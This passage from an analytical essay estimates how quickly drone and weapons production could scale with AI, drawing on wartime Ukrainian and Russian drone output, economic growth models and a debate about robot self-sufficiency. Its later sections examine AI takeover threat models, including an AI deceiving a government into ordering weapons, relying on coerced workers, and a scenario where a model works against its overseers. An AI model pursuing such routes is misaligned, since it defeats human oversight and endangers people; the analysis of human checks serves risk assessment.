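The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change, using the output of power plants and other utilities as a proxy for the size of the economy, since everything needs energy. With plausible construction delays and savings rates, utility output takes about four to five years to double. In one typical case, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. The model assumes that investors move at once and that robots can already do the work, so the real start could be slower. But an economy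 that had already begun to automate would have less to change.

An economy that takes several years to double for the first time grows much more slowly than wartime drone production did, but drones are a tiny part of the economy. The $500 billion that a billion cheap quadcopters would cost is less than 2% of what the United States produces in a year. A country could build a hundred times as many drones without enlarging its economy if it moved enough people, machines and materials from other uses, as wartime governments did. In Binder's model, too, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, while total output takes years to double.

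Binder's one-year doubling time is mostly evidence about the stage after an AI has used up what it can take from other industries. Before that, the wartime record is better evidence. The doubling time matters in the longer run because, as Binder points out, a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production, of weapons or anything else.

Binder thinks growth could also be faster than the tables imply. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* drops the assumption that factories keep today's methods. Firms without human staff would need no offices. Factories would use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a 30-year lifespan is wasteful when the economy doubles every year. Some industries might return to methods from 1947, which used more labour and less machinery, though nobody has tried running a modern steel industry that way with robot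 workers. Together these changes bring the doubling time down to four to eight months. Binder is confident about eliminating offices but much less confident about the other changes.

### From 10 million drones to a billion

Suppose production starts at 10 million drones a year, the rate Zelensky claimed for Ukraine in July 2026. Reaching a billion a year would require a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings, so it would take 6.6 times the doubling time. The table uses four doubling times and then adds Forethought's tenfold gain and a limit on parts.

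| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Doubling alone | With a tenfold gain | With the gain and limited explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | Middle of the recent wartime range | 5.5 years | 2.8 years | 5.8 years |
| 12 months | Forethought and Binder, roughly | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 16 months | Slow end of Denain and Rivière's range after a surge | 8.9 years | 4.4 years | 5.8 years |
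| 33 months | World trend before any surge | 18 years | 9.1 years | 9.1 years |

A tenfold gain equals 3.3 doublings, so it halves the wait in every row. Getting the gain over three years instead of all at once makes little difference, adding about a month in the 10-month row.

The last column applies the component ceiling for military explosives, which is currently about 50 million small drones a year. If explosives output doubled every 16 months, the recent pace for American and European shells, it would take 5.8 years to reach enough for a billion drones a year, however much the drone factories improved. With doubling alone, the ceiling would matter only in the fastest row, where it would increase the time from 5.5 years to 5.8.

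The figure of 50 million armed drones a year is a rough estimate. If the world already makes three times as much explosive as the estimate assumes, the wait falls from 5.8 years to 3.6. If armies keep half of the explosive for artillery, the wait rises to 7.1 years. If explosives output does not grow, AI cannot raise armed drone production above 50 million a year.

The time needed to reach a given output depends on the starting point and the goal as well as the doubling time. An AI that began with one factory making 10,000 drones a month would need 13 doublings to reach a billion a year, or 13 years at 12 months each. More than six of those years would be spent reaching 10 million a year. From 10 million, it would take only 3.3 doublings to reach 100 million a year, which is more than ten times Ukraine's estimated FPV output for 2026. Reaching a billion would take twice as many.

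The table also assumes a constant doubling time. Forethought expects it to shrink, because robots become cheaper to make as factories gain experience. Based on past learning curves, it estimates that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. If it took three doublings, and the doubling time started at 12 months, output would double three times in the first three years and three more times in the next year and a half, reaching a billion after about 4.7 years instead of 6.6. Forethought thinks the robot stock might eventually double in days or weeks.

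Wartime drone output in both Ukraine and Russia has taken longer to double as the industries have grown. People did the work in both cases, so the record is not evidence of what robots could do. But it is a good reason not to base a forecast on shrinking doubling times before anyone has observed them.

### Would the best factories' methods spread?

Forethought's factor of 3 for better-run firms is the weakest of its three numbers. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder cites US statistics showing that a plant in the top tenth of its industry makes only about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Studies suggest that better management, research, software and education account for about a third of the spread. The rest comes from factors such as location, pricing and measurement errors, which an AI could not copy from one plant to another.

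Closing a third of a 50% gap would raise output by about 17%. Replacing the factor of 3 with this gain lowers Forethought's combined multiplier from 12 to 4.7. Wartime doubling times already include hiring, so leaving out the extra workers as well lowers it to 2.3. Reaching a billion drones at 12 months per doubling would then take 5.4 years, compared with 6.6 years without any gain and 3.3 years with a tenfold gain.

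Trials of AI guidance on the factory floor have also found gains much smaller than a factor of 2. In *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026), eight people assembled a product while a camera tracked their hands and a screen guided them. Their overall scores improved, but they did not work faster or fail fewer stages. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a pilot on a working line at a Silverline factory, where AI cut the time for one step, a quality check, from 82 seconds to 61. This 25% saving was well above the project's 10% target.

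These were narrow systems that watched for particular objects and movements. An AI that understood the whole factory could redesign the product and the line, the kind of change that gave Vyriy its big gain. It could also outperform today's best plants. Still, no published trial has come close to doubling what workers produce, so the tenfold gain is better treated as an optimistic case.

### Would parts keep pace?

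Binder's tables count every industry's needs, so they allow for the steel mills and mines that must grow with the factories. Mining is about 1% of output, and even large increases in its cost barely slow the economy. Oil is the exception, because building four times today's stock of machines and buildings would nearly exhaust it. An economy that ran on solar or nuclear power instead would double in somewhat under two years. According to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

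The tables are too coarse to show a shortage of a single specialized part. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that advanced chips might be the real bottleneck, since chipmaking is very complex and plants take years to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment the economy would need, so builders could make up for long delays by starting more plants. The reader still thought a shortage might appear after several doublings. Another reader suggested that production of older kinds of chip would be much easier to scale up. Drones mostly use those older chips, so a shortage would probably affect the AI directing the factories more than the drones they make.

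An industrial boom could also divert parts from drones, because robots need motors, magnets and batteries too. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery in the early years and the prices of physical goods to rise. AI data centres have already put similar pressure on supplies of the optical fibre that cable-guided drones use.

Forecasts that do not assume capable AI predict much slower growth. *Princeton Study Maps Raw Material Risks as Drone and Robot Output Scales* (Oxford, 2026) reports researchers' estimates that by the late 2030s commercial drone production could grow up to tenfold, and output of humanoid and four-legged robots up to a hundredfold. The researchers warned that rapid growth in both drones and robots could strain supplies of a few critical materials. For drones, tenfold growth over 12 years means doubling about every 43 months, even slower than the present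 trend.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

Economists mostly doubt fast growth because of what they call weak links. If people must still do one step in making a product, that step limits how much can be made. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the American economy this way and finds that most past gains came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. The tasks that people still do then limit total output.

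*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites two modest forecasts from the paper, that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, growth rises to 13% a year by 2040, according to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply. The blogger expects at least 30% because they think automation will come sooner. An economy doubles in 5.7 years at 13% annual growth and in 2.6 years at 30%. Binder's estimate of four to five years for the first doubling falls between the two.

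In reply to the weak-links argument, Binder calculates that if people must still do one task in twenty, output can grow twentyfold before factories need more workers, because the workers freed from the other nineteen tasks can all move to the remaining one. Binder expects someone to have automated that last task by then. Jones and Tonetti could accept this calculation and still disagree about how many tasks would need people, and for how long. Binder also assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining task, which is more likely if it is fitting cables than if it is repairing a chip plant.

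The objection is weak for drones. If a drone takes 4.8 hours of factory labour, as in the earlier estimate for a whole Ukrainian plant, making a billion drones a year would take about 2.5 million workers without further automation. If machines did 95% of the work, 125,000 people could do the rest. Suppliers would need many more people, but a large industrial country could find them. Forecasts of national income are also a poor guide to weapons output, because they include services such as haircuts, lessons and medical care, which could stay slow and expensive while factories multiplied.

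Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the gains from AI but may hasten the dangers, because a person who wants to do damage needs to break only one link. Weapons manufacturing falls somewhere between these two cases, because an arsenal needs a working supply chain, but a much shorter one than a whole economy does.

### How long would adoption take?

A working technology still takes years to reach most factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that the industrial explosion would start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first capable general-purpose robots. Regulation could slow it further. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) listed regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation among nine arguments against expecting economic growth about ten times faster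 than today's.

Binder replies that such delays postpone the explosion but don't stop it. Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, and an AI that can do a worker's job might fit into a firm as easily as a skilled new employee. Binder also argues that if one country held back, another would go ahead and become much richer. A few years of adoption time, Binder writes, is tiny compared with the uncertainty over whether AI of this kind will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

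That is fair for forecasting the century, but less helpful for estimating how much warning people would have once such an AI existed. With a 12-month doubling time, a tenfold gain and enough explosives, going from 10 million drones a year to a billion takes 3.3 years. Two years of slow adoption at the start would make that 60% longer. Ukraine's biggest FPV makers took two to three years to get going, and Ford's bomber plant took three to reach its planned rate, so a delay of that length would be ordinary.

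## Could an AI build weapons at this rate without human cooperation?

Every wartime growth rate comes from an industry that a government wanted to succeed. Ukraine's and Russia's drone makers had legal authority, state money, workers, foreign suppliers, and a public that wanted or at least tolerated the weapons. An AI acting against people's wishes would start without any of these. How many it could obtain, or do without, depends on whether it advises managers, directs human workers, or runs factories without people.

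| What the makers had | AI advising managers | AI directing human labour | Autonomous factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The owners have it | Owners or officials must hand over control | Still needs land, power and permits |
| State money | The firm wins contracts | Business income might replace it | The same, with a smaller wage bill |
| Willing workers | The firm hires them | Needs thousands, who must agree or not know | None in the plant, many at its suppliers |
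| Foreign suppliers | They sell to the firm | They sell until they object to the buyer | The same, until machines make every part |
| A public that wants the weapons | The firm benefits from it | People must not object | People must not shut it down |

Money would be the easiest form of human support for an AI to replace. A million FPV drones at $500 each cost $500 million, which a large population of AI workers might earn from ordinary business. In a CNN report carried by RNZ (2025), David Albright said Alabuga's growth reflected the Russian state's long-term contracts to buy whatever the plant made. An AI making drones for its own use would not need a buyer, so it would avoid the shortage of orders that left Ukrainian factories idle in 2025.

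Legal authority is much harder to get. Ukraine rewrote its certification rules for drone makers. Russia gave Alabuga land and two half-built halls and, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), extended tax benefits for some drone manufacturers. Authority matters most for explosives, because governments own or buy from nearly all of the few plants that make them. An AI working through an ordinary company might build unarmed drones in large numbers, but arming millions of them would require a government's consent.

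People will sometimes build weapons without having chosen to, as many of Alabuga's foreign recruits did. But Alabuga had state backing and still struggled to fill its places. An employee told Ukrainska Pravda that recruitment had come to resemble a spam campaign, with staff working through databases of phone numbers and email addresses. Some recruits spoke to journalists.

An AI making FPV drones would need fewer people than Alabuga does. At 4.8 hours of factory labour per drone, a plant making a million a year would employ about 2,500 people. The AI would need all of them to keep coming to work and none of them to alert the authorities.

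Russia's experience also shows that a weapons maker can keep increasing output when many countries refuse to sell to it. The United States and the EU began sanctioning firms connected to Alabuga in December 2023, but output kept rising, largely because China kept selling to Russia. An AI that governments knew to be hostile would need a supplier as large as China, and China would have as much reason as any other country to refuse.

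Governments have run into trouble when they lacked just one of these things. Ukraine was short of money in 2025, Alabuga was short of workers in 2022, and the Pentagon was short of suppliers in 2026. An AI facing open opposition would lack several of them at once. Coefficient Giving similarly argues that AI today can cause physical harm mostly through people, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to agree.

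### Two routes to an AI-run arsenal

In some published scenarios, governments hand the build-up to AI because they fear their rivals. In *AI 2027*, one such scenario, the AI gets everything in the table from the two governments it advises. By late 2027 it might be able to seize power openly, but it works through officials because people could probably still switch it off. In the interview that Rodriguez summarises, Kokotajlo says governments might agree because whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence would gain enormous economic and military advantages.

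In other scenarios, AI builds despite human opposition. One example is *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a short story by the AI safety researcher Clymer. Its AI still depends on human recruits for manual work, and the surviving armies attack its sites. Clymer calls the story a worst nightmare, not a prediction, and gives no rate of weapons production to compare with wartime drone production.

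The wartime record is much better evidence of how fast an AI could build weapons with government support than without it, because the drone makers had that support as they grew. If an AI had the same support, a doubling time of 8 to 13 months would be a reasonable starting point, and better planning might shorten it.

An armed group under blockade is a closer comparison for the second route. Hamas began making rockets in Gaza in 2001, and common estimates put its stock in October 2023 at 10,000 to 30,000. Ukraine now makes 30,000 FPV drones in about 31 hours. Rockets are bigger than FPV drones, and Gaza had little industry, so an AI with good factories might make weapons much faster than Hamas did. But Hamas governed a territory and had willing recruits and help from Iran, advantages a hostile AI might not have.

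People could help an AI build weapons without knowing they were helping it. If an AI deceived a government into ordering the weapons, production would grow as fast as the government could expand it. Deception is therefore a more plausible way to build a large arsenal than a hidden factory, at least while factories need people.

### What outsiders could see

Outsiders knew about the Alabuga drone plant almost from the start. In June 2023 the White House published a satellite photograph of the site, according to Iran Watch, about three months before regular production seems to have begun. That summer the Washington Post obtained internal documents from the plant. Its report, carried by the Press Herald, cited researchers who judged the work at least a month behind schedule. In the autumn the Institute for Science and International Security found that new construction in a September satellite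 image matched a leaked floor plan, according to The Jerusalem Post. At that point, neither the United States nor its allies had sanctioned the plant's owner.

Contracts, invoices and customs documents seen by Reuters revealed the output of Russia's second plant, in Izhevsk, which satellites could not show. By 2025 Moscow was showing off Alabuga, which Albright took as a sign of confidence. In 2026 even a student research team could publish an analysis of Alabuga's new defence towers from open sources, according to the Intelligence Studies Project's *ISP Tearline Team Reports on Russia's Construction of Defense Towers* (2026).

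Bermudez and colleagues traced the drone complex from two unfinished buildings in 2021 to as many as 116 in early 2026, but they stress that images alone cannot confirm production rates. The Institute for Science and International Security followed the plant more closely than almost anyone and still forecast less than a third of its later output. Ukraine's small workshops are harder to count, and estimates of their output come from officials, company accounts and the press rather than from images.

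The warning did not stop the build-up either. Six months passed between the White House photograph and the first sanctions, and Alabuga's output grew more than twentyfold over the next three years. Russia wanted the factory, and its opponents had limited means of stopping it. If a government believed that an AI's factories were its own, they might stay open even though everyone could see them, because nobody with the power to close them would want to.

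### What happened when factories came under attack

Ukrainian drones first struck the Alabuga zone on 2 April 2024, causing damage visible in satellite images. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) found that a roof was being repaired about a week later. The drones did not hit the production halls directly, possibly because metal cages covered the halls' roofs.

Output appears to have risen after the strike. The institute estimated that the plant had supplied about 4,500 drones by April 2024. According to leaked documents, it made 5,760 from January to September 2024 and less than half that number in all of 2023. If the 2023 total was close to half, Alabuga made 400–540 drones a month before the strike and 690–830 a month afterwards. These are ranges because the estimate could date from the start or end of April. The two sources also may not count exactly the same drones.

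Bermudez and colleagues date the start of construction on two new production buildings to about March 2024, and both were complete by about September. The buildings added 41,600 square metres to the original 76,000. All Eyes on Wagner found that Russia launched more drone attacks in the last quarter of 2024 than in the previous 23 months combined.

A second strike, in April 2025, left a crater between a former Ford building and a block of staff offices. It caused minimal damage to the grounds, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga April 2025 Post Attack Analysis and Defensive Site Identification* (2025).

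Attacks on other plants may have had more effect. In June 2025 Ukraine hit a factory in Cheboksary that makes navigation antennas for drones and missiles, and the head of the region said the factory had temporarily suspended production. On 1 July a strike on the Izhevsk plant killed three people. The Ukrainian air force counted about 5,400 Russian long-range drone launches in June, 6,300 in July, 4,100 in August and 5,600 in September. The damage could explain the August dip, but Vladimir Putin met Donald Trump in Alaska that month, so Moscow also had a diplomatic reason to launch fewer drones.

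The larger fall in launches in June 2026 may have come from the switch to jet-powered models. In that case, the design change reduced Russia's drone supply more than any known strike on Alabuga did.

Strikes have raised the cost of production even when they have not cut output. Russia has put up netting and towers and is now moving workshops underground. *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) cites an independent analyst's estimate that the underground workshops cover about 42,000 square metres, slightly more than one of the original halls. Builders and materials used for protection cannot be used to expand production.

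Ukraine publishes no count of the drone workshops it has lost, but rapid growth may explain why the losses have not shown up in its production totals. Destroying a factory that makes 10,000 FPV drones a month would remove about 1.4% of the country's estimated 2026 output. An industry that doubles every 10 months grows by that much in six days. If a strike removed a quarter of Alabuga's capacity, and output there was doubling every 12 months, the plant would need about five months to recover.

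Big sites in Ukraine have been more vulnerable. In August 2025 Russian missiles badly damaged a factory that the Turkish drone maker Baykar was finishing near Kyiv.

None of this shows that drone plants would survive a determined campaign. Ukraine has mostly used drones with small warheads against Alabuga, which is more than 1,000 km from the Ukrainian border, and has often preferred other targets. In October 2026 its long-range strikes concentrated on oil refineries, military airfields and plants that help make ballistic missiles, according to Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in October* (2026). An AI's factories might face the air forces of several major powers without a state's air defences to protect them.

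In the Second World War, Germany built about 25,000 aircraft in 1943 and 40,000 in 1944, despite heavy bombing of its aircraft plants. Allied bombers turned to its synthetic fuel plants in May 1944, and by September aviation fuel output had fallen by more than 90%, leaving many of the new planes unable to fly. Bombing a scarce input was more effective than bombing the factories, and armed drones also depend on a scarce input, military explosives.

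### How long would an AI need people?

An AI that no longer needed people could keep making weapons if they refused to cooperate, though they could still attack it. Ajeya Cotra writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AIs would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz, turn it into chips, and build the robots that do all this, without any human help. In January 2026, she thought AIs might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

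In a debate with Cotra on this question, Timothy B. Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

Cotra notes that factories already build thousands of humanoid robots a year. She thinks they are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them is weak, and AI is improving quickly. Early software did one mental task, but then language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, from very broad training. Early machines likewise each did one physical task, and she expects general-purpose robots to follow a similar pattern. Chip companies have a strong reason to automate, since AI developers want more chips than factories can make. Cotra also raises the possibility that superintelligent AI could skip humanoid robots and design tiny self-copying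 machines inspired by biology.

Lee's doubts come from watching sidewalk delivery robots. Six years earlier, he had written that they seemed about to be everywhere because they worked well. The company behind them has grown a great deal since then, but they are still not everywhere. Human hands sense touch and control force far better than current robots can. A human body also works for decades and repairs itself, while a robot whose elbow motor fails every week may not be worth owning. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary abilities to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable machines.

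Robot production gives a rough check on Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years. Going from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 to 100 million a year would take between 12 and 13 doublings. At one doubling a year, the pace Cotra offered as a hypothetical, that would take almost 13 years, which is within Lee's range. At the recent pace of one doubling every six months, which Denain and Rivière distrust, it would take a little over six years. Cotra and Lee therefore disagree less about how fast factories could scale up production of a good robot than about when such a robot will exist.

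Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee asked what would happen if every employee in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. Restarting the plants might take decades, because thousands of workers know how particular machines misbehave. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on those jobs because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn them by trial and error. The first argument is weaker for obscure suppliers, such as small mines, than for chip plants, because automating them earns little.

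Cotra and Lee would both watch humanoid robots over the next few years. Cotra would look for steady improvement in robotic hands and in the number of robots built, and she would move her dates later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if the number of cheap, reliable humanoids grew quickly, even if their hands were clumsy.

Cotra and Lee would draw different conclusions from progress in specialised machines. Cotra would count any spread of automation through chipmaking and power supply as evidence for her view. Lee expects specialised robots to take over 95–99% of many jobs while a person does the rest. If robotics advanced rapidly but few companies built humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential.

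An AI takeover may become possible before AI can do without human workers entirely. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI systems running. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to support a takeover. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough, because the remaining tasks are scattered around the world. If a factory needs metal from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine.

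Lee accepts that an AI could direct willing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can replace them, though he hopes people would not be willing. A drone factory needs far fewer people than the whole supply chain behind AI, so an AI could run one long before becoming self-sufficient. But the factory would still depend on millions of people elsewhere for its battery cells, magnets, electricity and transport.

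### Why attacking people would stop production

An AI that attacked the people who supply its factories would lose those factories. A drone plant with three months of parts in stock could run for at most three months after the battery makers, miners and power workers died, and for less if the electricity failed first. It could not expand, because the machines for new lines also come from suppliers. The AI's own chips would eventually fail too, with nobody to replace them. This is why Cotra argues that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would be "taking themselves down with us".

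An AI's dependence on human labour gives people less protection than it may seem to. Drones the AI had already built would still fly after the factories stopped, so a large stockpile could do great harm even if nobody could replace it. An AI might also misjudge how much it depended on people, or not care whether it survived. It also would not have to kill the people it needed. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take and keep control of the world while people still did key physical tasks. Dependence on human labour is therefore a better reason to doubt early extinction than to doubt early conquest.

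### Who sets the pace

Factories need workers, but how fast an AI could produce weapons depends largely on human decisions. The most direct is who may order weapons, because production capacity sits idle without orders, as it did in Ukraine in 2025. If only accountable officials could approve weapons orders and supplies of explosives, an AI could not use its planning skill to produce armed drones without their agreement.

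Russia could turn unfinished halls in the Alabuga economic zone into a drone plant because the state controlled the zone. In peacetime, the owner of a car factory or camera-drone line can refuse to convert it to make weapons, and workers can quit. If an AI controlled the company that owned the plant, the owner would no longer be a check, leaving only the workers, the suppliers and the law.

Limits on how far AI may direct the work are the hardest to enforce, because people can keep the formal power to approve plans after losing the ability to judge them. By mid-2028 in the scenario *AI 2027*, the AI still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations. They have a better chance to stop in autumn 2027, when researchers tell a joint committee of company and government representatives that an earlier model may be working against them. A Chinese rival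 is two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model.
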